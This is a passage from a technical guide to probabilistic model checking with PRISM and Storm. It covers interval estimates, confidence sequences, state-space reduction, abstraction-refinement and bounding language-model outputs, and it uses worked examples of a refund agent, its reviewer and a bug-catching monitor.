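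Schnitzer and colleagues extend this to probabilities that are related but not equal. In one example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance of successful communication is a weighted average of the two channels' reliabilities, with known weights that depend on the rover's position. Suppose we estimate from data that one channel's reliability is between 0.7 and 0.8 and the other's is between 0.5 and 0.7. At a position where both channels count equally, the chance of success must then be between 0.60 and 0.75. This holds even if the rover has never been there, in which case an ordinary interval model would have to use the interval from 0 to 1.

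Including the relationships can greatly narrow the estimated range. From 100,000 simulated runs of a rover model with about 192,000 states, the standard method with pooling put the success probability of the best policy between 0 and 0.797 at a 99.9% confidence level. With the relationships included, the range was 0.488 to 0.515 at the same confidence level.

Both methods depend on the assumed relationships being true. The reviewer may well find some kinds of error harder than others, and pooling would hide this. The extended method partly checks the assumed relationships. If no reliabilities fit all the ranges at once, the relationships are probably wrong, but passing this check does not prove them right.

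### Learning the parts separately

A modeller can also estimate the components of a system separately if they change independently. Suppose a system has ten machines, each either working or broken, and each machine's next condition depends only on its own current condition. The system has 1,024 possible states, so a single table of transition probabilities has over a million entries. A factored model needs only 20 probabilities, two for each machine. Every observed step also provides data on all ten machines.

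In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) tested this on several benchmarks, including a model of aircraft avoiding a collision. Learning the full table took a million simulated runs to reach a certain performance guarantee, while their best factored method took 60,000.

Part of this gain comes from how the ranges of different components are combined. PRISM multiplies the ends of the ranges when modules synchronise, which allows some combinations that cannot occur. In an example from the paper, one component fails with a probability p between 0.2 and 0.6, and another with a probability q between 0.1 and 0.3. PRISM's method gives these ranges:

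| Outcome | Range |
|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Only the first fails | 0.14 to 0.54 |
| Only the second fails | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Neither fails | 0.28 to 0.72 |

Nature can then choose a probability of 0.18 that both components fail and 0.14 that only the first fails. These values are incompatible, because 0.18 requires p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.42 that only the first fails. The paper's best method adds constraints that exclude most of these impossible combinations. On seven benchmarks, it matched the exact worst case to the reported precision, while multiplying the interval endpoints gave results that were 8% to 36% too pessimistic.

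As with the two similar reviewers, separate tables underestimate how often the machines fail together if they share a cause of failure, such as a power supply.

### Looking at the data more than once

The ranges so far assume that the modeller decides in advance how much data to collect. Many people collect some data, compute a range, and continue if it is too wide or the result is disappointing. Each time they recompute the range, there is another chance that it will be wrong. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show that with common methods such as Clopper–Pearson, repeating this indefinitely can make a wrong range certain to occur eventually. They found this mistake in most earlier work on learning MDPs step by step.

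One solution is to divide the permitted error probability among the looks. Suppose the modeller checks the results after every 100 reviews and allows an error probability of 2.5% at the first look, then half as much at each later look as at the one before. The total stays below 5% however many looks there are. If the reviewer never misses an error, the upper bound on the probability of harm is 1.1% after 200 reviews and 0.8% after 300. The modeller can therefore establish the 1% limit at the third look, whereas a single look planned in advance would have needed only 147 reviews.

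A confidence sequence goes further and allows a look after every observation. One version compares two sets of predictions for the reviewer's results. One set always uses a fixed candidate miss rate m₀, and the other uses the Laplace estimate from the checks so far. The modeller rejects m₀ when the other predictions have made the observed results more than 20 times as probable. If m₀ is the true rate, this ever happens with probability at most 5%. After n checks without a miss, the condition for rejecting m₀ is

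```
1 / ( (n + 1) · (1 − m₀)ⁿ ) > 20
```

The reviewer needs 446 checks without a miss to establish the 1% limit this way. That is about three times as many as with a single planned look, but the modeller can stop at any time.

For whole models, the comparison is more favourable. Kueffner and colleagues tested 20 methods on a set of benchmark MDPs. Their baseline, the only earlier method they knew to be sound, needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model. Their most efficient method directly bounds the average value of the next state, which is all that value iteration needs, instead of estimating each transition probability separately. These guarantees assume that the transition probabilities stay the same during data collection, so they would not cover an agent whose developer updates it halfway through.

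## Reducing the number of states without changing the answer

Many of the additions in earlier sections, such as miss counters, countdowns and separate variables for what an agent perceives, multiply the number of states in the model. One refund agent has four states, so ten of them side by side have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Adding a deadline monitor with 103 states can raise this to 108 million. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call this tendency to grow exponentially the state space explosion problem.

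A modeller can often undo much of this growth without changing the result, but each method works only under certain conditions.

### Removing variables

A variable can go if it affects neither the specification nor anything that the specification depends on. The modeller can find such variables by working backwards through the PRISM file:

1. Start with the variables in the specification and its labels.
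2. Look at each command that changes one of them, and add the variables in its guard, in its probabilities and on the right-hand side of the relevant updates.
3. If the command synchronises with others, add the variables in their guards too, because those guards can block it.
4. Repeat until nothing new appears, then delete the remaining variables.

Volk and colleagues reasoned similarly when they modelled a children's board game. They left out the number of players, because the players cooperate, and the contents of the basket, because only the fruit still on the trees determines who wins.

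Removing a whole module can still change some results, even when its variables affect nothing relevant to the specification. Suppose two refund agents run side by side in an MDP, and the specification concerns only whether the first one causes harm. Removing the second agent leaves the maximum probability of harm at 1/11 but raises the minimum from 0 to 1/11, because a policy can no longer run the second agent forever while the first one waits. Under fair policies, both models give 1/11. With a deadline, the minimum differs even under fair policies, because the second agent can use up the steps.

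Some variables matter only part of the time. In the earlier model with sensing, deciding and acting, the variable `r` records the chosen reviewer and keeps its value after the review. Adding `(r'=1)` to every outcome that starts a new round or ends the run reduces the model from 20 states to 15. The maximum and minimum probabilities of harm are still 1/11 and 1/21.

### Merging equivalent states

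Two states can become one if they have the same labels and the same future. To make this precise, divide the states into blocks. For a Markov chain, all states in a block must have the same labels, and any two states s and t in the same block must satisfy

```
sum over u in C of P(s,u)  =  sum over u in C of P(t,u)
```

for every block C. In an MDP, each action available in s must have a counterpart in t with the same total probability of moving to each block, and vice versa. If the specification uses a reward, the rewards must match as well. Each block then becomes one state of a smaller model, which gives the same answer to every reachability question about the labels. This relation between states is called bisimulation, and for Markov chains the merging is also known as lumping.

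The condition concerns totals, so the individual probabilities can differ. Suppose the refund agent's working state is divided into small and large requests:

| From | to small | to large | to error | to done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small request | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Large request | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Both rows give a total of 0.85 for more work, so the two states merge into the original working state.

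To find the largest possible blocks, a tool starts with one block for each combination of labels and splits a block whenever its states have different total probabilities of moving into some block. For the original refund agent, the label "harm" gives the blocks {w, e, d} and {h}. Only e can move to h, so it gets its own block. Then w and d are separated because only w can move to e. Every state now has its own block, so the model cannot be made smaller by merging states.

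Which states can merge depends on the labels. If the only question is how many errors occur before the run ends, the model needs no label for harm. The end states d and h then merge because both loop forever, and the three-state model still gives an average of 5/11 errors.

Errors that the reviewer always catches cannot be merged with errors that the reviewer never recognises, however the errors are labelled. The first kind leads back to work with probability 1, and the second leads to harm with probability 1. Merging them would require averaging these probabilities. The earlier model did this, with three looks at each error, and got 0.4% instead of 9.1%.

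Two states cannot be merged exactly if their totals differ even slightly. Probabilities estimated from separate counts are almost never equal, so a modeller who believes two states behave alike should pool the data for both before building the model.

Storm merges states automatically if the user adds the switch `--bisimulation`. In an example from *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026), this reduced a model of an attack on Bitcoin from 11,475 states to 7,551. Building, merging and saving the model took less than three seconds. PRISM can also merge states this way, and the experiments in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) ran PRISM's implementation on all the discrete-time Markov chains in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set.

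Merging can produce reductions that a modeller would miss. It would shrink the 15-state model above to 10 states if "harm" is the only label and action names do not matter. For example, once the agent has seen that no work is left, all the remaining states lead safely to the end, so they form one block. However, a tool normally has to build the full model before it can merge states.

### Replacing identical agents with counts

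If ten agents are identical, it usually doesn't matter which of them has made an error, only how many have. The model can then store the number of agents in each of the four states. There are 13 × 12 × 11 / 6 = 286 ways to divide ten agents among four states, so the 1,048,576 combinations become 286:

```
mdp

const int N = 10;
const double m = 0.2;
formula w = N-e-d-h;    // agents still working

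module agents
  e : [0..N] init 0;    // agents with an unnoticed error
  d : [0..N] init 0;    // agents that are done
  h : [0..N] init 0;    // agents that have caused harm

  [work]   w>0   -> 0.85:true + 0.05:(e'=e+1) + 0.10:(d'=d+1);
  [review] e>0   -> 1-m:(e'=e-1) + m:(e'=e-1)&(h'=h+1);
  []       d+h>0 -> true;
endmodule

label "harm" = h>0;
```

`Pmax=? [ F "harm" ]` returns 61.4%, or 1 − (10/11)¹⁰, the same result as for ten separate modules. A hundred agents would need only 176,851 states in this form.

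The model can be smaller still if the specification is only about whether any agent ever causes harm. Nothing after the first harm can change the answer, so the modeller can add `h=0` to the first two guards. All states with harm then loop forever, and the modeller can merge them into one.

| | Separate modules | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,048,576 | 286 |
| Stop at the first harm | 255,879 | 121 |
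| Merge the harmful states | 59,050 | 67 |

In a Markov chain, the probabilities also have to depend on the counts. If each agent is equally likely to take the next step and four of the ten are working, a working agent takes it with probability 4/10. The two commands above would instead be chosen with equal probability.

The PRISM manual gives an example of this kind, with N identical components and a unit that repairs them one at a time. The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which events have rates instead of probabilities. One variable, f, counts the broken components. Any of the N − f working components may break next, so f rises at N − f times the failure rate of one component. It falls at the repair rate, however many are broken. With ten components, the model has 11 states instead of the 1,024 needed to track each component separately.

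Counting works only if swapping two agents changes nothing, so it fails if the specification refers to one particular agent or if the agents have different reviewers. If five agents have a careful reviewer and five have a careless one, the modeller can still count each group separately, which gives 56 × 56 = 3,136 states.

Counting also fails if it matters who is next to whom. Suppose ten agents form a ring, each sees its two neighbours, and two of them have cheated. With the cheating rates from Vaid's networks (44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others), two cheaters side by side have two honest neighbours, and the expected number of new cheaters is 1.00. If the cheaters are far apart, they have four honest neighbours, and the expected number is 1.84. The count is two in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Rotating or mirroring the ring makes no difference, however,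 so the 1,024 possible arrangements of cheaters and honest agents can be merged into 78 states. If all the agents see one shared record instead, the number of cheaters is enough.

### Storing a large model compactly

Model checkers can also keep every state but store the model in less space, using what is known as symbolic storage. A binary decision diagram represents a set of states as a series of yes-or-no questions about the variables and stores identical parts only once. A multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD) has numbers at its ends, so it can store transition probabilities.

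The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of the questions. Suppose each of ten agents has a yes-or-no flag, and a monitor keeps a copy of every flag. The diagram for "all the copies are correct" has 32 nodes if each copy comes directly after its flag. It has 3,071 nodes if all ten flags come before the copies, because it then needs a separate branch for each of the 1,024 combinations of flags.

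PRISM takes the variable order from the model file. Its manual recommends placing related variables close together, and variables related to most of the others near the start. Two variables are related if one affects how the other changes, or if both appear in the same expression. The same advice applies to the order of modules.

PRISM has four main engines, which should all give the same result:

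| Engine | Switch | Storage | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (default) | `-h` | Model as a diagram, results as a list | Most models |
| Sparse | `-s` | Builds a diagram, then converts it to a table | Faster, but for models about ten times smaller |
| MTBDD | `-m` | Model and results as diagrams | Very large, regular models |
| Explicit | `-ex` | Lists of states and transitions | Few reachable states among many combinations |

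The MTBDD engine performs best when the model contains few distinct probabilities, so it is better suited to ten copies of one agent than to a model with a separately estimated probability for every transition. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) compares a new tool with Storm's symbolic engine and likewise attributes the differences in speed to diagram size. PRISM supports POMDPs and interval models only in its explicit engine, so a modeller who adds probability ranges gives up symbolic storage.

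### How large a model can be

PRISM's manual gives 10 to 100 million states as the normal limit for the default engine on a typical PC. The MTBDD engine has handled 10 to 100 billion states in some case studies. By default, PRISM limits the memory for decision diagrams and for Java to 1 GB each, and the switches `-cuddmaxmem` and `-javamaxmem` raise these limits.

The explicit engine needs more memory for each state. Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou measured this in 2026 on warehouse robot models with about a million states. PRISM took 46 to 130 seconds and used 5 to 7 GB. At that rate, the 108 million states of the ten agents with a countdown would need more than 500 GB.

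Most published test models are smaller than these limits. *The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set* lists the number of states for 384 settings of its models, and only 28 have more than 10 million. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) reports that Storm's explicit engine fully built 202 of 204 benchmarks in the 2023 tool competition.

A small increase in a model's parameters can still make it too large for a checker. *Inform* (2024) reports that raising one of the four population counts in an epidemic model from 2 to 6 increased Storm's running time for one property from 3 seconds to almost 12 hours. For larger populations, Storm ran out of memory. Simulation with the Modest Toolset took about 17 minutes at every population size, but it gives only a statistical estimate.

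Some tools avoid building the whole model. STAMINA, which uses parts of Storm, can produce a small, partial state graph for other checkers to analyse. For continuous-time chains, PRISM offers a method that discards states whose probability falls below a threshold, by default 10⁻¹². The answer can then be wrong by as much as the probability of the runs that leave the explored part. This error is usually small, but for a very rare kind of harm it may be larger than the probability of the harm itself.

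### Solving a large MDP in blocks

*Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou, 2026) proposes SHARP, a method that keeps all the states but divides them into blocks. SHARP solves each block separately, using the current values of the neighbouring states as fixed inputs. When those values change by more than a threshold, it solves the block again. It also splits blocks in which the values vary widely.

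On the largest warehouse models, SHARP reduced the time for computing the expected number of steps from as much as 118 seconds to about 66, but it needed 17 to 20 GB of memory, roughly three times as much as PRISM. On a wireless network protocol, whose parts interact constantly, SHARP took 5.3 seconds instead of 0.05. The comparison used SHARP's fastest configuration for each model. On the warehouse models, that configuration never split a block after the start, so the speedup came from solving the model in blocks rather than from refinement.

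SHARP's answers are nearly exact. For probabilities, the error is at most

```
(ε + η) / α
```

where ε is the tolerance within each block, η is the largest remaining mismatch between blocks, and α is the lowest probability, in any step, that the run ends. The experiments used a tolerance of 0.000001 and a threshold of 0.001 for the mismatch, and α was 0.0005. The guaranteed error could therefore be as large as 2, which is useless for a probability. The measured differences from PRISM were below one in a million in one set of tests, but a safety claim would need a much stricter threshold.

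### Checking components separately

Compositional checking analyses components one at a time, without building the combined model. Two components with 10,000 states each can have 100 million states together, so the separate models are much smaller. But each component's behaviour depends on the other, so the modeller has to state an assumption about how the other behaves.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a two-step rule for verifying a system of two components. The first step is to show that component 1 satisfies a property A with at least a given probability, whatever its surroundings do. The second is to show that component 2 satisfies the specification in any system where A holds with at least that probability. The combined system then satisfies the specification. Both A and the specification must require that something bad never happens.

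Suppose a coding agent writes one change per run, which contains a bug with probability 0.1, and a monitor lets 5% of bugs through. Checking the monitor requires no assumption about the agent, because even if every change has a bug, the monitor lets none through in at least 95% of runs. Checking the agent assumes only this bound. In the worst case, the monitor's failures all fall on runs with a bug, so the rule guarantees only that a bug gets through in at most 5% of runs. The actual probability is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

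The guarantee is valid but ten times too pessimistic, because the assumption does not include how often the monitor sees a bug. A circular version of the rule uses properties of each component to check the other. The modeller first proves a simple property of the monitor on its own, then assumes it to prove a second property of the agent, and finally assumes that second property in another check of the monitor to prove the specification. In this example, the check of the agent could establish that at least 90% of changes have no bug, but the modeller would still need to choose properties that capture how the two probabilities combine.

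## Abstractions that give bounds instead of estimates

Exact merging requires states with the same future behaviour, and in many models few states qualify. A modeller can also merge states that behave differently, but then has to decide how the merged state behaves. Averaging its members' probabilities gives an estimate with no guarantee of accuracy. Having the checker choose the member that minimises the result, and then the one that maximises it, gives a lower and an upper bound on the true probability.

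### Merging two kinds of error

Suppose again that the refund agent's reviewer always catches four errors in five and never recognises the fifth, and now looks at each error only once. The detailed model has a separate state for each kind of error:

```
[] s=0 -> 0.85:(s'=0) + 0.04:(s'=1) + 0.01:(s'=4) + 0.10:(s'=2);
[] s=1 -> (s'=0);     // the reviewer always catches this kind
[] s=4 -> (s'=3);     // the reviewer never recognises this kind
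```

The probability of harm is 1/11, or 9.1%.

If the modeller merges states 1 and 4 and averages them, the result depends on the weights. Equal weights give a miss probability of 0.5 and a 20% probability of harm. Weights of 80% and 20% give exactly 1/11, because they match how often runs visit the two states. In a larger model, finding these weights usually means solving the detailed model, which the modeller wanted to avoid. The weights also go out of date if fraudsters start sending more forged receipts.

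To get bounds, the modeller gives the merged state one command for each kind of error and leaves the choice open:

```
mdp

module refund
  s : [0..3] init 0;    // 0 working, 1 error of either kind, 2 done, 3 harm

  [] s=0  -> 0.85:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=1) + 0.10:(s'=2);
  [] s=1  -> (s'=0);    // in case the reviewer catches this kind
  [] s=1  -> (s'=3);    // in case the reviewer never recognises it
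  [] s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "harm" = s=3;
```

`Pmin=? [ F "harm" ]` returns 0 and `Pmax=? [ F "harm" ]` returns 1/3. The true value must lie between these bounds, but they are too far apart to show whether it is within a limit of 10%. Splitting the merged state again gives 1/11, which is within the limit.

The range is this wide because the two kinds of error are complete opposites. If the agent made many kinds of error, with miss rates between 0.18 and 0.22, merging them all would give a range of 8.3% to 9.9%, which would confirm the 10% limit without any splitting. The modeller could then write the miss rate as a range, as in an interval MDP.

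### Which results carry over

The merged model is a conservative abstraction, meaning that its bounds are guaranteed to contain the true probability. To build one from an MDP, the modeller takes every action of every state in a block and adds up its probabilities by target block. If μ(t) is the probability of moving to the detailed state t, the abstract action moves to block B with probability

```
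μ_A(B) = sum over t in B of μ(t)
```

The abstract state offers all the actions obtained this way. It can therefore match every step of every state it contains, a relation known as simulation. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the consequence for reachability:

```
Pmin(abstract) ≤ Pmin(detailed) ≤ Pmax(detailed) ≤ Pmax(abstract)
```

A specification such as `P<0.4 [ F "harm" ]`, which must hold for all policies, is therefore true of the detailed model whenever it is true of the abstract one. A specification that is false of the abstract model may still be true of the detailed one. For example, `P<0.1 [ F "harm" ]` is false for the merged refund agent but true for the detailed one.

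For queries about whether something can happen at all, the direction is reversed. If `E [ F "harm" ]` is false in the abstract model, no run of the detailed model leads to harm, but if it is true, the path to harm may exist only because the abstraction merged states.

### Predicates instead of a list of states

Predicate abstraction builds the abstract model directly from the program text, without first building the detailed model. The modeller or a tool chooses yes-or-no questions (the predicates) about the variables, and each combination of answers is one abstract state.

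Suppose the refund agent's model stores the refund amount, up to 10,000 dollars, and the account balance, up to a million. These two variables alone have about ten billion combinations of values. Replacing them with the predicates "the amount exceeds the balance" and "the amount needs approval" leaves four combinations.

For each command, a constraint solver then searches for values of the variables that satisfy the guard and lead from one abstract state to certain others. If such values exist, the abstract model gets that transition. The solver doesn't have to list the detailed states, so the method works even when there are infinitely many. However, n predicates can produce up to 2ⁿ abstract states, so the choice of predicates matters a lot.

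### Keeping the agent's choices apart from the merging

In the merged Markov chain, all open choices come from the merging. An MDP already has choices of its own, and the construction above mixes the two kinds together. Suppose the refund agent can again choose between two reviewers, and half of its errors are hard to spot:

| Miss rate | Easy error | Hard error |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 5% | 15% |
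| Careless reviewer | 15% | 25% |

The overall miss rates are 10% and 20%, so the true minimum and maximum probabilities of harm are 4.8% and 9.1%, as before. If the modeller merges easy and hard errors, the merged state has four open choices, with miss rates from 5% to 25%. The checker then returns a minimum of 2.4% and a maximum of 11.1%. The modeller cannot tell from this whether the agent could keep the risk below 8% by choosing its reviewers well.

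Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, proposed treating the abstract model as a game between two players. One player picks the kind of error, which is the choice that the merging introduced. The other then picks the reviewer, which is the agent's own choice. Solving the game for each combination of aims gives two pairs of bounds:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
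|---|---|---|
| Minimum probability of harm | 2.4% (easy error, careful reviewer) | 7.0% (hard error, careful reviewer) |
| Maximum probability of harm | 7.0% (easy error, careless reviewer) | 11.1% (hard error, careless reviewer) |

The agent can therefore keep the risk below 8%, since the minimum is at most 7.0%.

*A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) describes an extreme case in which the minimum probability is close to 0 and the maximum is close to 1. A single pair of bounds then has to run from about 0 to about 1, so the abstraction looks useless even if it is almost exact. With separate pairs of bounds for the minimum and the maximum, the gap within each pair measures how much precision the merging has lost. Their program splits blocks until this gap is small enough.

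In one example from Kwiatkowska and Parker, abstraction reduces a protocol with 1,048,575 states to a game with 627. The 2010 prototype built the full model in PRISM before reducing it, so it could not handle models too large for PRISM. Later versions combine the game with predicate abstraction, which removes this restriction.

Splitting also adds work, because the tool must rebuild every transition into the block and may then have to split the states those transitions come from. *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* (Bryce, Musliner and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for models with real-valued clocks by leaving the abstract states whole and storing separate bounds for different clock values within each one. On one benchmark, PRISM's game-based method needed 73 rounds of refinement and 86,380 abstract states, while the paper's method needed a graph of 37 nodes. The paper's method was up to 108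 times faster.

### Refinement guided by counterexamples

Another way to decide what to split is to examine why the abstract model fails the specification. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) starts with a coarse abstraction and splits it only where it has produced a false alarm. CEGAR had already been used successfully on non-probabilistic systems when *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) adapted it to MDPs.

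For the refund agent with the merged error state and a limit of 10%, the procedure is as follows:

1. **Check the abstract model.** If the maximum were at most 10%, the specification would hold for the detailed model and the procedure would stop. Here it is 1/3.
2. **Take the worst-case policy.** In this case, the policy sends every error to harm.
3. **Collect its most probable paths to harm until their total exceeds the limit.** The agent can make a catchable error immediately (4%), after one more step of work (3.4%) or after two (2.9%). In all three paths the error then leads to harm, and together they have a probability of 10.3%.
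4. **Check whether the detailed model can follow these paths.** It can follow none of them, because a catchable error never leads to harm. The counterexample is therefore spurious.
5. **Split the state that made the false path possible, and start again.** The new predicate is whether the reviewer recognises the error. The maximum falls to 1/11, and the specification holds.

If enough of the paths had been possible in the detailed model to exceed 10%, the specification would have been false. Step 4 works because the tool labels each outcome of a command, so it can identify a path that began with a catchable error even though the merged state does not record this.

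In non-probabilistic model checking, a single path to harm refutes the claim that harm never happens. A path with probability 4% does not refute a limit of 10%, so a probabilistic counterexample generally has to be a set of paths. *Probabilistic CEGAR*, by Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, points out that the worst-case policy produces a whole Markov chain, usually with loops and therefore infinitely many paths. Their method collects a finite set of these paths, starting with the most probable.

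This set can be large. If the limit were 33%, just below the merged model's maximum, a counterexample for the refund agent would need 29 paths, even counting paths that differ only in the kind of error as one. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009) showed that finding the most probable path is a shortest-path problem, but also found that counterexamples are typically excessively large.

A set of paths can also be spurious even though each path in it is possible. Suppose the abstract model merges runs that start with a new customer and runs that start with a returning one. Only new customers can follow one path to harm, which has a probability of 6%, and only returning customers can follow another, which has a probability of 5%. The two probabilities add up to more than 10%, but no actual run faces more than 6% from these paths. Hermanns and colleagues work backwards along each path to find the starting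 states from which it is possible, then search for the starting state whose paths have the largest total probability. If this total is too low and the remaining paths could not make up the difference, the counterexample is spurious and the tool has to separate the starting states.

### Neural networks as policies

The same procedure can check an agent whose policy is a neural network. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) uses policy predicate abstraction, which includes a transition in the abstract model only if the network would choose the transition's action in at least one of the merged states.

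A false alarm can also occur when an abstract state contains situations in which the network picks a dangerous action, but runs only ever reach situations in that state where it doesn't. The tool has to detect this and add predicates that approximate where the network changes its decision. This takes much more computation than checking the environment alone, so the tool does it last.

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on 32 combinations of a planning problem and a trained network, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. In one of the problems, the agent stacks blocks that may fall, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table.

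| Result | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Finished, with bounds at most 0.05 apart | 16 |
| Ran out of time or memory, with bounds less than 0.3 apart | 5 |
| Ran out of time or memory, with an upper bound still at 1 and a lower bound below 0.2 | 11 |

In ten of the 16 finished cases, the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the worst starting state was at least 95%, and in the other six it was between 17% and 41%. The method therefore gave precise answers about bad policies, but the experiments do not show how well it would certify a policy with a risk of 1%. In eight cases the tool had to collect more than 10,000 paths for a counterexample, and in six of these it ran out of time or memory.

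General-purpose checkers did much worse. The researchers translated the networks into the input languages of five tools, including PRISM and Storm. Only Storm solved even one case, which took it 180 seconds. The new method took less than 80 seconds on that case.

### Physical systems and false self-loops

A vehicle's position is continuous, so any finite model of it has to merge states. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible positions, speeds and headings into a grid of cells and works out which cells the system can reach from each cell in one step. Its systems are deterministic and its specifications have no probabilities, but the same problems arise in probabilistic models.

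The guide lists four common mistakes. The cells may fail to cover every possible state, or the model may omit some possible transitions. The modeller may delete suspicious behaviour without proving that it cannot happen. The specification may also mishandle cells that lie only partly inside a region. A conservative specification counts a cell as part of the goal only if the whole cell lies inside the goal, but counts it as part of an obstacle if any of it lies inside the obstacle.

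Even a correct abstraction can be too pessimistic, and self-loops are a common cause. Suppose the refund agent always finishes after exactly 50 steps, and the modeller merges all the steps before the last into one "busy" state. The agent can go from busy to busy, so the abstract model has a self-loop there. The worst-case policy can take this loop forever, which the real agent cannot do, so the minimum probability of ever finishing drops from 1 to 0.

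Peper and colleagues remove a self-loop if they can show that every run leaves the cell within a fixed number of steps. Removing the loop changes the number of steps a run takes but not whether it eventually reaches its goal, so the resulting model is unsuitable for checking deadlines.

In one case study, a steered vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving the area. The table shows the share of truly safe starting cells that the checker could verify as safe, for three ways of calculating where a cell's contents can go:

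| Method | With self-loops | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest enclosing box | 19.2% | 19.6% |
| Tighter polygon-like shape (polytope) | 19.5% | 40.1% |
| Sampling | 24.0% | 63.0% |

Removing the loops helped a lot, but only when combined with a tighter calculation, because boxes include many cells that the vehicle cannot reach. Sampling includes no impossible transitions, but it can miss possible ones. It gives 99% confidence that a randomly chosen state has less than a 1% chance of making a transition that the samples missed. A safety claim based on the 63% result has to include this qualification.

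Counterexample-guided refinement did less well. In another case study, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Starting from a grid of 400 cells with boxes, refinement raised the verified share from 8.1% to 43.0%, but it took 77 minutes and produced about 6,500 cells. An ordinary grid of 10,000 cells took less than a second to build and gave a verified share of 83.6%. For the steered vehicle, refinement with boxes reduced the verified share from 9.4% to 4.5%. For a system with only two or three variables, it makes sense to try a finer grid first.

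### Cutting the output tree of a language model

Language models need a different kind of abstraction. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over thousands of candidates. The possible outputs form a tree, which is a Markov chain with one state for each partial text. The full tree is far too large to build, but most candidates at each step are very unlikely, so a tool can cut their branches.

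*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) keeps the most probable tokens at each step until their total probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a maximum. The probability of the discarded tokens goes to a terminal state, and Storm checks the resulting tree. The results apply only to this restricted version of the model. With a threshold of 90%, each step can lose up to 10% of the probability that reaches it, or more if the maximum number of tokens is reached first. If each step loses 10%, the total loss after 20 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

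Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, turn the lost probability into an error margin. For any property of the finished text, they prove that

```
P(tree) ≤ P(language model) ≤ P(tree) + P(cut)
```

The lower bound holds because every path in the tree is a real path with its original probability. The upper bound assumes that every branch the tool cut would have satisfied the property.

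Suppose a language model writes the refund agent's payment instructions. Harmful instructions in the tree have a total probability of 0.5%, and the branches the tool cut have a total probability of 3%. The probability of harm is then between 0.5% and 3.5%. Checking `P<0.01 [ F "harm" ]` on the tree alone returns true, because the cut branches count as safe. The correct query, `P<0.01 [ F "harm" | "cut" ]`, adds the cut branches to the target and returns false.

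Spieker and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that plans manufacturing steps for machine parts. They had versions trained on different shares of the same dataset. The tool cut tokens with a probability below 0.5% and paths with a probability below 0.01%. These are averages over all test inputs:

| Share of data used in training | Valid plans in the tree | Cut | Range for a valid plan |
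|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.8% | 86.3% | 12.8% to 99.1% |
| 15% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 90.7% to 100% |
| 70% | 97.4% | 2.6% | 97.4% to 100% |

The last two versions both got every plan right in an ordinary accuracy test, which considers only the most probable output. The tree shows that they put different amounts of probability on other outputs.

The bounds are less reassuring for violations. In the version trained on 10% of the data, no plan in the tree had its steps in the wrong order. But the tool had cut 15.5% of the probability, so the average risk of a wrongly ordered plan could still be as high as 15.5%.

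Refinement can restore the cut branches with the highest probability. For the version trained on 30% of the data, five rounds reduced the median probability cut from 4.8% to 3.5%. For the version trained on 1%, they reduced it only from 92.9% to 91.9%, because the probability was spread over too many unlikely branches. Even for the best version, lowering the token threshold by a factor of 50 left about 1.9% of the probability outside the tree. The tool therefore could not verify a safety limit of 1% for this version unless it could show that the missing branches are harmless.

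The method also takes a lot of computation for longer or more varied texts. For a larger model that writes chemical formulas, even trees limited to 20 tokens had an average of 13,150 states and took about eight minutes to build for each prompt. This approach seems far from practical for an agent that writes thousands of tokens, which still needs coarser states, such as "working" and "unnoticed error".

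### When bounds are worth their cost

For a small handwritten model, bounds take almost no extra work. The modeller gives the merged state one command for each kind of member, as in the refund example, and runs `Pmin` and `Pmax`. If the bounds show whether the specification holds, the model is detailed enough. Otherwise, the modeller can split the merged state whose members differ most in their risk of harm and compute the bounds again.

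Automatic refinement is mainly useful when the detailed model is too large to build or has continuous variables. For a model that fits in memory, exact merging gives a definite answer and is usually simpler. Much of the software for automatic refinement is research prototypes, although PRISM uses the game-based method for models with clocks, and Storm has its own abstraction-refinement engine. The refinement loop planned for TriCEGAR would be a form of automatic refinement.

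An average is good enough for a forecast, but a safety limit requires the upper bound, as with an assumed mix of tasks. The midpoint of the range has no special meaning. For the merged refund agent, it is 16.7%, nearly twice the true value.

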